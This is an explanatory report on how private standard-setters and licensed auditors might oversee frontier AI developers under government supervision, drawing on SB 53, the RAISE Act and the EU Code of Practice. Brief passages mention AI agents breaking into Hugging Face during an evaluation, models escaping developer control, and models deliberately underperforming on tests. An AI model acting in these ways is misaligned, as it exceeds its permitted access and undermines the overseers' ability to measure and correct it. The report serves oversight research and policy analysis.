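# Private standards and independent audits for frontier AI under government oversight

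## Background: standards, audits and the place of government

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. A few companies develop them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, and have so far mostly decided for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes growing demand from policymakers, advocates and parts of the industry for outsiders to share in that decision. Under some proposals, private organisations would write safety standards and audit the developers, while a public authority would set the goal and supervise those organisations.

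### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

There is no agreed line between frontier models and ordinary ones. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as one whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) prefer to measure performance, because they think danger depends on what a model can do. They count any general-purpose system that is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. A computing threshold lets a developer tell before training starts whether the law will apply, but a company that learns to train more efficiently could build a very capable model without reaching the threshold. SB 53 partly allows for this by requiring California's Department of Technology to reconsider the definition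 every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027.

The laws address a narrow class of harm. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm from information that is already public in much the same form.

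Other schemes cover more kinds of harm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules by CSIS, a Washington research institute, notes that the European Union's rules also include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at emotional dependence on chatbots, which neither California's law nor New York's covers.

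### What outsiders cannot see

Most outside assessment of frontier models relies on public products and public information. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The public product refuses to answer. The researcher learns that a safeguard worked on that day against that wording, but learns little about what the model could do without the safeguard. That ability matters if a thief copies the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which make up the model) or if a user finds a way around the refusal. Measuring it requires a version with the safeguards turned down, which developers do not offer to the public.

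Published test results are of limited help. Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model's properties and risks. Brundage and colleagues point out that this public information rarely gives the exact test conditions or lets readers see whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Companies have a legitimate reason to withhold some details, since a full account of how a model might help someone make a weapon could be useful to weapon-makers. Some risks also arise outside public products. Companies use powerful models internally before release, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

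Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that test models or certify products, including METR and UL Solutions, and these organisations could gain from a market in audits. However, readers can check the argument from confidentiality against any system card instead of taking the contributors' word for it.

### The vocabulary of checking

An electric kettle goes through most of the steps proposed for AI. The first is a *standard*, a written set of requirements or test methods, which might state how hot the kettle's handle may become and how to measure it. A standard written by a non-governmental body is a *private standard*, even when a law refers to it. An *evaluation* is a test. A laboratory evaluates the kettle by boiling it and measuring the handle's temperature. An AI evaluator gives a model tasks to find out what it can do or tends to do, for instance whether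 it can break into a computer network.

In an *audit*, which is broader than a test, someone independent of the company systematically examines its claims, systems or practices against stated criteria. At the kettle factory, an auditor would read the test records, compare the kettles on the production line with the sample sent to the laboratory, and ask what the firm does about complaints. *Certification* is the formal statement that a product or company meets a standard, often in the form of a mark. The mark of Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, appears on 22 billion products a year, according to Brundage and colleagues.

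*Accreditation* is confirmation by a recognised body that a laboratory or auditor is competent to do a defined kind of work. A *licence* is permission from the state to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. In many places, for example, an electrician needs a licence to wire a kitchen, but a shop doesn't normally need one to sell a kettle.

The mark on the kettle is only as reliable as the test behind it, and accreditation protects the buyer only if a careless laboratory can lose it. Neither protects the buyer if the standard requires testing for the wrong thing. Kettle standards draw on long experience of burns and electric shocks, but the Center for Democracy and Technology observes that it is still very hard to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know.

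Audits of AI developers can serve two purposes. A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what the law or its own safety policy requires. An adequacy assessment evaluates whether the policy would reduce the risk enough if the developer followed it perfectly. A developer can therefore pass a compliance audit even though its safety policy is inadequate.

It also matters who does the checking. A manufacturer that tests its own kettle carries out a first-party review. A supermarket chain that tests a sample before placing an order carries out a second-party review, because it is a separate firm with its own interest in the deal. A third-party review is done by a body outside the transaction, such as an independent laboratory. European product law uses both first-party and third-party reviews. For most goods that carry the CE mark, the manufacturer declares that the product meets the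 requirements, but it must base the declaration on tests, keep technical records and accept legal responsibility. For high-risk products, an accredited outside organisation, known as a notified body, must review the design and test the product.

Most safety testing by AI developers is first-party. A bank that tests a model before buying access performs a second-party review. OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's systems. These assessments don't fit the categories well, because a competitor is neither a customer nor disinterested.

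### Three arrangements

Governing frontier developers involves writing rules, checking whether developers follow them, and acting when they do not. Self-regulation leaves these tasks to industry and direct public regulation gives them to government, while supervised private governance lies between the two.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The developer or an industry group | The developer, or an outsider of its choice | Customers, investors and public opinion |
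| Private governance supervised by the state | Private standard-setters, within a goal that a public authority lays down | Private auditors under a public supervisor | The supervisor or the courts, which can act against developers and against auditors |
| Direct public regulation | The legislature or a government agency | Government inspectors or examiners | The agency or the courts |

Medicines are an example of direct regulation. The United States began requiring approval before sale after a toxic preparation of the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Company auditing is closer to the middle row. Private accounting firms examine companies' accounts, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit corporation created by statute, sets the auditing standards, inspects the firms and disciplines them. For AI, the middle row would need a *supervisor*, a public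 body that licenses, registers or otherwise oversees private auditors or standard-setters. Some proposals use the name *independent verification organization*, or IVO, for an auditor with this kind of public approval.

Real systems do not fit neatly into these categories. American aviation has a strong public regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, but over the years the agency delegated so much of its checking to manufacturers that Boeing self-certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX, the airliner whose two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

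### Safety frameworks

Frontier AI began in the top row, where its main instrument is the safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out how it assesses, limits and manages catastrophic risk. The company usually names a dangerous ability, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, and sets a threshold at which it would become a serious concern. It then tests each new model against the threshold. If a model reaches it, the framework calls for protective measures, such as stronger filters on the model's answers or tighter security around the weights, and the company reviews whether these suffice before releasing the model.

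Safety frameworks spread through voluntary commitments. Leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and CSIS finds the same core in nearly every later scheme: companies write and publish a framework, assess the risks and reduce them. A framework cannot provide independent scrutiny, because the company chooses which capabilities to worry about, sets the thresholds, runs the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the framework, while competing to release its next model.

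### The disclosure laws: SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California and New York turned this voluntary practice into a legal duty. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, puts its heaviest obligations on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, their risk thresholds and safeguards, protection of unreleased weights, use of outside assessors and handling of risks from internal use. They must review the framework at least once a year and, if they make a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

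By the time it releases a model, a developer must also publish a transparency report. A large developer's report must summarize its risk assessments and state how far third-party evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

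New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely resembles California's law, following an amendment described in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same definitions of frontier model and catastrophic risk and requires the same framework and transparency report. It is stricter in places, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident and raising the maximum penalty to $3 million after a first violation. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act, charge its costs to the large developers and have the power to make further rules. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with this office. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contact persons but not safety, so the requirement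 does not amount to a safety licence.

Under both laws, a large developer that breaks its own framework violates the statute, but neither law provides for inspections. The law firm Akerman noted that the two states had no clear mechanism for verifying compliance, so the Attorney General must first learn of a breach from an incident, a company document or an insider. New York may find it harder than California to learn of breaches, since CSIS found no whistleblower protection in the RAISE Act.

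The laws also set no standard for how good a framework must be. They require a developer to describe its thresholds but not to set them at any particular level. Because developers are penalized for breaking their commitments, a cautious one has some reason to commit to less. Publication creates pressure against this, since critics can compare frameworks and see when a company weakens one. It is uncertain how strong that pressure is, particularly because developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security.

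Outside review remains optional. A developer must describe its approach to third-party assessment and disclose how much took place, but it may have done none. The California and New York legislatures both considered going further. The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) includes an earlier draft that would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have done only a compliance audit, reporting on whether the company had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, and sent a summary to the Attorney General. Legislators removed the clause. New York's first version also contained a third-party obligation, but CSIS reports that it met fierce opposition and was left out of the signed text.

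Audits returned to the agenda within months. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act's amendment on 27 March, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, legal alert). In June the White House issued an executive order with a voluntary scheme for government access to models before release. The same month, the sponsors of two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, said they would amend the bills to work together (MLex, *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems*, 2026). On 6 July Illinois became the first state to require third-party audits of frontier developers (DLA Piper, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). The leaders of six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. In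 December the FRONTIER Act, which would license private auditors, was still a proposal.

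## The argument for private governance supervised by the state

The idea of putting private bodies between the government and AI developers is older than the bills of 2026. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), a paper they drafted a few months after OpenAI released the language model GPT-2. Other writers have changed the design since then, but the argument has stayed much the same. It has five premises:

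1. Developers left alone will provide less safety than the public would want.
2. Legislatures and agencies lack the knowledge to write good technical rules for AI and the speed to keep them current.
3. Private expert bodies can have both the knowledge and the speed.
4. A government can hold those bodies to public goals more easily than it can regulate the developers.
5. Competition among the private bodies will improve their methods.

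Premise 1 is an argument against self-regulation, and premise 2 is an argument against direct public regulation. A reader could accept both and still doubt that private governance would do any better. Premises 3 to 5 are needed to show that it would, and all three depend on the private bodies being competent and independent. Later sections examine whether those conditions hold.

### Regulatory markets

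A fuller version of the proposal, Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023), starts from two deficits. Governments have a technical deficit because statutes, agency rules and court decisions are poor tools for controlling systems whose behaviour even the designers cannot fully predict. Governments usually leave the technical detail to industry standards bodies. Hadfield and Clark think this creates a democratic deficit, since many of the details are choices about values, such as what counts as unfair treatment by a hiring system, and the people making them would answer to companies instead of voters.

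Under this model, the government chooses an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, and requires every car-maker to hire one of them. Each regulator decides how to reach the outcome. It might write rules and penalize violations, as an agency would, or collect data from the cars and train a model to spot dangerous driving. The government tracks accidents involving the cars of each regulator's clients, and it can suspend or revoke the regulator's licence if the accident rate is too high.

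Car-makers can switch regulators, so the regulators have to compete. In theory they compete only on cost and efficiency, not by offering lower standards, because a regulator that misses the government's target loses its licence. Hadfield and Clark want competition mainly because it would encourage invention. They point out that investors put billions into making AI more capable and very little into tools for governing it. A market in regulation would give engineers at AI companies a reason to leave and build such tools. It would also let investors take risks on several methods at once, which Hadfield and Clark do not expect government agencies to do.

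For frontier models, they use biological weapons as their example. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed red-teaming company. These companies attack a model to see what dangerous help they can extract. A group of experts would run the licensing and judge applicants by a broad principle. Each applicant's work should justify high confidence that the best known attacks on the model would not help terrorists produce toxins. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence, review the licensees often at first, and add more exact measures as they learned.

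Cars crash often enough for a government to compare the crash rates of one private regulator's clients with another's. Catastrophes from frontier models should be far too rare for that, and a year without one is almost no evidence about which red-teaming company did good work. The government would have to judge the companies' methods instead, which is much of the technical work that the market was supposed to do for it. Hadfield and Clark accept that the government would still need its own experts.

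Several countries could also license the same private regulator. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators of facial recognition. Three check the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one asks panels of people, much like juries, whether the system treats different groups fairly. Each country licenses the regulators it trusts, and a company picks one that gives it access to the markets it wants. The countries don't have to agree on a common rule, which is an advantage when they include the United States and China.

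### Voluntary certification, IVOs and audits

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary system of private regulation, unlike the compulsory one that Hadfield and Clark favour. A legislature would set up a commission of officials and outside appointees to license private bodies. Each body would publish its own safety and security standards, certify the developers that chose to join, and audit them once a year. Certified developers would gain protection from some lawsuits. The commission could investigate a private body and revoke its licence for negligence, but it would have no broad power to make rules, so that it could not grow into an ordinary regulator. The private bodies would oversee whole companies instead of single models, because developers now update their models almost every week.

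Ball's reasons come largely from public choice economics, which studies officials, politicians and lobbyists as people with interests of their own. A single regulator for a general-purpose technology would attract lobbying from every profession that AI threatens. Lawyers or doctors, for example, could press it to require a licensed human to review any AI output that competes with their work. Ball also asks why Americans, who distrust monopolies in most things, assume that regulation must have only one supplier. If there were several licensed bodies, one could specialize in models whose weights anyone can download and another in start-ups that build agents. Developers could also stay outside the scheme if they thought ordinary liability law treated them better.

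Developers' freedom to stay out is also a weakness, since the least careful developer may be the one that uses it. Brundage and colleagues warn that partial participation puts the cost of audits on responsible companies and leaves the public exposed to risks from the others.

Fathom, an American non-profit, has spent two years developing a version built around independent verification organizations (IVOs). Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* proposes that the government set safety standards in terms of outcomes, that licensed IVOs compete to verify that AI systems meet them, and that developers opt in to gain public trust and legal clarity. Fathom wants the builder, tester and standard-setter to be separate entities, whereas Ball would let the same private body write the standard and check compliance with it.

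Fathom expects competition among IVOs to raise the standard of testing. According to its *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, an account of a workshop in February 2026, typical evaluations try a handful of prompts, while some real failures emerge only after hundreds of turns of conversation. Panellists also observed that the market for independent assurance had not yet appeared at scale, because demand from industry was too weak and venture capitalists were reluctant to invest in a business that had not shown it could grow.

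The IVO model has nevertheless reached Congress. According to the Institute for Law and AI, the draft Great American AI Act would put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, in charge of a system of IVOs and authorize $100 million a year for CAISI. Under a later bill from the same sponsors, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), licensed IVOs would assess whether the largest developers' safety frameworks are adequate.

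Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine and report, and others to make the rules. Auditors would assess a developer against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The government would set minimum requirements for auditors' competence and independence, accredit or supervise them, and punish negligent or misleading audits. Brundage and colleagues call this arrangement "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen". They propose that a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the accounting oversight board, set standards subject to the government's final approval.

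These four proposals agree on a good deal, but they are not independent. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when the 2025 paper came out, and the paper names Hadfield and Clark's work as one of its largest sources of inspiration. Ball and Bri Treece of Fathom both contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and Hadfield gave the keynote at Fathom's workshop. Fathom says it takes no money from corporations, but Clark's company is one of the developers that private regulators would oversee. These ties don't make the argument wrong, but they make the agreement weaker evidence for it than it looks.

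### Would developers police themselves?

Premise 1 does not require developers to be reckless. A developer that delays a model bears all of the resulting loss in sales and competitive position, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, which economists call an externality. Even a company that cares about those people has to compete with companies that care less. Brundage and colleagues describe pressures inside the company as well. Managers with a launch date to meet may push the safety team to narrow its tests or approve a model early, and members of close-knit teams tend to keep their doubts to themselves.

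President Trump is more confident in the companies. After meeting their leaders on 29 September 2026, he said, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). He added that the Justice Department and the FBI already provide regulation. Earlier that day, he had promised never to stifle the technology's growth. Some executives, including Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, hold a similar view. Both have played down fears of runaway AI and stressed that each company is responsible for the safety of its own products.

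Recent events give this view some support. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model because of cybersecurity risks. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House meeting, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company sometimes decides not to train a model at all. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and laptops, and Altman quickly made a similar commitment, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Developers also have commercial reasons to be careful. Ball expects them to rely heavily on their reputations when selling to corporate customers, especially in regulated industries.

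These examples show that some developers hold back some of the time. But Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that the Mythos decision showed the public was relying on the discretion of a few executives, and that another chief executive might have chosen differently. Amodei's own proposals also count against leaving safety to each company. In September he called for the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic could carry out one part of his plan alone, but the rest required coordination with other companies and with governments. If a company could slow down alone without falling behind, it would have much less need to ask its rivals to slow down too.

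Executives may have other motives for asking for rules, so their statements are imperfect evidence. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed compulsory third-party reviews. The endorsement could reflect real worry about the race, or the fact that a large company can afford reviews more easily than a start-up. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology analysis of OpenAI's proposals, Khan (2026) compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up meets just as it reaches the frontier.

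The president's point about existing law enforcement is weaker. The Justice Department and the FBI mostly act after someone has committed a crime, and setting a risk threshold too high or cutting a test short is not usually a crime. Khan similarly objects to relying on liability because a penalty after a biological attack or a loss of control does not undo the event.

Premise 1 seems right about catastrophic risk, where the harm to outsiders could be many times larger than anything a company has to lose. It is less convincing about ordinary faults, such as unreliable answers or buggy code, because customers notice these and can switch to a competitor.

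### Could the government do the work itself?

Ball gives an example of technical rules falling behind. Many laws and bills identified frontier models by the computing power used to train them. Developers then began to produce "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from a further stage of training. Many of the thresholds would have missed these models, although they were plainly at the frontier. Legislatures can respond to such changes, as California's did in SB 53 by counting later training. Some definitions take much longer to write. Khan notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and that, four years later, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

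The private sector also has more of the experts. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the companies building them. This supports premise 2 but is a problem for premise 3, because a private auditor would have to hire from the same small group.

However, a state can write precise rules quickly. Hadfield and Clark describe how China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023 and how, by 2024, an official standards committee had turned them into numerical tests. A developer must keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones. It is harder to say whether these rules are good, since they measure only how a model responds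 to a prepared list of questions.

Democratic governments have also built some expertise. Brundage and colleagues report that CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Ball is otherwise doubtful about a government regulator but concedes that both countries' institutes have hired able people.

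Ball has better evidence that agencies lack money. The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces American limits on the export of AI chips, a policy that has often had support from both parties. Ball wrote in 2025 that Congress still had not given the bureau enough money to do this properly, and that the bureau's computer systems were outdated. If this is typical, an agency with the right experts and powers could still fall behind for lack of money.

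Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, thinks the government should review powerful models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that he accepts that outside testers can help developers but argues that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he complained that the president's voluntary scheme "lacks real teeth".

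Gottheimer introduced his alternative, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before releasing them or deploying a substantially modified version, and hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, or up to 60 with an extension, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. In general, a developer could deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. The bill has gone to two House committees.

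Having an agency examine each model avoids part of the difficulty in premise 2, because Congress does not need to anticipate every technical detail in a statute. The government also has classified intelligence and specialist knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that a private auditor would struggle to match.

### Five developers

Khan also argues that the government could assess frontier developers directly, because there are only about five of them. The federal government uses private assessors to check the security of cloud services because there are too many services for officials to check themselves. For frontier AI, Khan argues, direct assessment might be faster than creating a private industry from nothing. It could also be more independent, because the developer would not be paying the assessor.

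If five developers each released a new or substantially modified model every two months, the NSA would have 30 reviews a year. At 30 days each, roughly two or three would be under way at any time. Tests of models that companies use only internally would add to the load, but one well-funded office could still handle it.

The small number of developers also weakens premise 4. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government could supervise perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies. With five developers and five auditors, the government would have as many auditors to supervise as developers. It might still benefit, because several auditors would give it several sources of information and each would have a reason to expose a rival that cheated. The small number of developers weakens premise 5 too. Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three companies could hardly sustain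 a competitive market of regulators, and five is not many more.

Supporters of private auditing can reply that the government is not ready, and Khan agrees with much of this. The government lacks access to models, the latest methods and enough qualified staff. Its salaries are far below the industry's, its evaluators would need clearances, and agencies have no established way to use classified data in model testing. However, a new private industry would also have to find staff and methods, so only some of these problems are reasons to prefer private auditors.

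A missed deadline is a more specific danger. Under Gottheimer's bill, a developer may deploy its model if the government fails to finish the review in time. OpenAI's proposal for testing by CAISI has a similar rule, and Khan objects that oversight would be weakest when the evaluator was busiest. Congress could fix this by replacing automatic permission with a limited extension, as Khan suggests, although developers would then have to wait longer when the government is late.

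Concern about government power is a reason for private auditing even if the state has the capacity to do the work itself. Governments already regulate, prosecute and run national security policy. Brundage and colleagues want other bodies to do most of the auditing so that institutions with different incentives and ways of failing share the oversight of AI. The choice of the NSA illustrates the concern, because an agency that breaks into foreign computer networks would see every leading model's hacking abilities before the public did and could have its own reasons for wanting a flaw left unfixed. Hatheway rejects relying on executives' discretion but thinks a review by intelligence officials under the influence of large technology companies would be no better.

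Ball also warns that developers may be less willing to share sensitive information with an agency that could use it against them, or pass it to another agency that would. They already exchange some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Ball believes a neutral private organization would be a better go-between.

Licensing private auditors would spread this power less widely than it first appears. An official who can revoke an auditor's licence can put pressure on the auditor and, through it, on developers. Ball tries to limit this by giving the commission narrow powers, but these would still include an absolute right to revoke a licence. Auditors could also become gatekeepers. The newsletter Amuse on X, which favours light regulation, argues that if only a few firms can do the assessments and each assessment takes months to schedule, the shortage could keep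 competitors out as effectively as a ban.

Khan considers a hybrid of public and private assessors reasonable, since the number of model versions and internal uses may outgrow what the government can handle. The government could keep the weapons and cyberattack tests that need classified knowledge, while private auditors examined what a 30-day review of a single model would largely miss, such as the company's internal use of AI, its security and how it makes safety decisions.

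## What a private safety standard could contain

An auditor examining a developer's security or internal use of AI needs criteria to judge them against. If the only rule is "take reasonable care", each auditor has to invent the details during the audit, and different auditors will invent different ones. A standard settles those details beforehand, as far as current knowledge allows.

### Four kinds of requirement

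A standard can require an outcome, a management process, a test method or the disclosure of facts. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025; "the Code") requires all four. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the groups of independent experts who wrote its Safety and Security chapter. Developers of the most advanced models can follow the Code to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

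The Code's central rule sets an outcome. A developer may go ahead with a model only if its "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms particular to the most advanced models, are acceptable. An outcome rule leaves the developer free to find the cheapest way to comply, and it doesn't go out of date when methods change. Such a rule works well for limiting how hot a kettle's handle can get, because a laboratory can measure the temperature. But nobody can measure very accurately the probability that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. When the outcome can't be measured, an outcome rule can easily turn back into self-regulation, because someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough, and under the Code the developer decides first.

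Process requirements govern how a company organizes itself. A company might have to hold a risk review before each release, make one executive responsible for the result and check every year that staff follow the procedure. Auditors have long experience checking requirements like these, and the same text can apply to companies with very different technology. However, a review committee can follow the procedure fully and still approve a dangerous model.

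A standard test method makes results comparable, which they often aren't now. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that outside assessors design their studies differently, partly because no technical standards exist for evaluating frontier capabilities. But a standard could also lead everyone to adopt a test that measures the wrong thing. The Forum warns that questions about pathogens may measure knowledge of general microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon, and that hacking exercises may measure skill at puzzles. Fixed tests, including China's numerical refusal tests, also become outdated, and developers can train their models to pass them.

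Disclosure rules require the least agreement about what is safe, which helps explain why California and New York relied on them. But a developer can comply with poor safeguards if it describes them truthfully, and it can choose which results to describe. The Code partly guards against selective reporting by requiring developers to include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation in their reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Five samples will rarely reveal an uncommon failure, but they could reveal that a broken tool stopped the model from completing any of its tasks.

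### Standards, best practices and safety frameworks

A standard has a text, a version and a date, and no single developer controls its wording. People often use the word loosely for a company's own safety framework or for a best practice, which is what people in a field regard as the best way to do something. A best practice may have no agreed text, and it changes as opinion changes.

The Code combines the three. It is a common text that requires each developer to write its own framework, and it often refers to best practice or the "state of the art". Samwald and colleagues define best practice as the methods that developers of these models accept as the best available at the time. The state of the art must go beyond that, to the forefront of research and technology. These references keep the Code current without constant amendment, but they also make part of it depend on what a handful of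 companies do. If all of them dropped an expensive test, an auditor would find it harder to argue that the test was still best practice.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to prevent that kind of decline. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes federal minimum standards for every large developer's framework. A regulator would draw on industry practice, government analysis and independent research, but would not simply average what companies do. If one developer showed that a stronger measure was feasible, the regulator could later require it of everyone. New science could justify relaxing a technical rule, but only if the public's margin of safety did not shrink.

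ARI would let developers contribute to the standards but not write them, so the standards would be public rather than private. The reasoning still applies to a private standard-setter, which would need some rule to stop its members from jointly lowering the requirements. A minimum standard that can only be raised has a drawback, because the regulator would have to prove that an outdated measure was useless before dropping it.

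### Documents that already exist

Some of the best-known documents on AI risk were not written for frontier developers. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes a management system for any organisation that makes or uses AI. The organisation sets a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An outside body can certify the system. A bank with a customer-service chatbot and a company training a frontier model can both hold the certificate. It confirms that the management system meets the standard, but not that any particular model is safe.

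The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in the same year, is looser still. It is a voluntary guide that sorts risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company can use it to find gaps in its own procedures, but NIST set no pass marks and issues no certificates. An auditor could report that a developer had considered every topic in the guide, but not that it had done enough about any of them.

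AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that connects certification with insurance for AI agents. It covers security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability and effects on society, and it combines outside audits with repeated technical tests. Insurance gives the standard-setter a reason to care about accuracy, since an insurer that approves a faulty agent may have to pay the claims. The incentive should work best for frequent, limited losses, such as those from an agent that leaks customer records or promises refunds it shouldn't. It is much weaker for catastrophes, because policy limits cap the insurer's losses no matter how large the disaster is.

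Frontier Model Forum reports deal more directly with catastrophic risk and draw on the experience of companies that build the models. The Forum presents them as describing current and emerging practice, and it acknowledges in its report on outside assessments that prescribed standards do not yet exist. Its member companies also differ in their aims and methods. The reports could supply material for a standard, but an auditor would struggle to use them as grounds for failing a company.

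The Code is therefore the closest thing to a standard for frontier safety. In July 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. It suggested that the chapter could shape practice elsewhere.

### Thresholds, evaluations and safeguards

**Risk thresholds.** The Code names four risks that every developer must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, the developer must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin for errors in testing, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. Its framework must include an estimate of when it will build a model that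 exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. ARI's list is similar but adds the automation of AI research. ARI would also require each framework to state when the developer will alert federal authorities.

The form of a threshold is therefore fairly settled, but no document described here states how much a model may improve a novice's chance of making a biological weapon before the risk becomes unacceptable. A standard-setter could choose a number, but it would be deciding how much danger the public should accept in exchange for a useful technology, and biologists have no special authority over that decision.

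**Capability evaluations.** Samwald and colleagues give more detailed requirements for tests. An evaluation must be accurate in its own setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and consistent when repeated. Testers must try at least as hard to draw out a dangerous ability as the criminals they are worried about would, and must reduce the risk that the model deliberately performs badly. They need adequate computing power and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code treats 20 business days of testing as suitable for most risks and methods.

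Outside evaluators must normally also take part. A developer can go without them if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed the process, or if the developer searches early and finds nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

These rules describe a good test but don't provide one. Chemists can check an instrument against a sample of known composition, but evaluators have no model with a known ability to help terrorists against which to check their tests. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that a small change in the wording of a prompt can alter a result, and that models give varying answers even under the same conditions. A standard could already require evaluators to record the prompts, settings and number of attempts, but it would be premature to fix one set of biological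 questions as the definitive test.

**Safeguards.** The Code lists examples that developers can choose from: removing dangerous material from training data, filtering what users ask and what the model answers, training the model to refuse, and giving access only to vetted users at first. The safeguards must withstand people who try to get around them, and developers must test whether they do. The Code doesn't set a maximum rate at which a filter may let dangerous answers through, and it would make little sense to set the same rate for every model. One mistake in 10,000 might be tolerable for a model with weak knowledge of biology, but not for one that could give expert-level help, especially if an attacker can make 10,000 attempts for a few dollars.

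### Security, internal use and decisions

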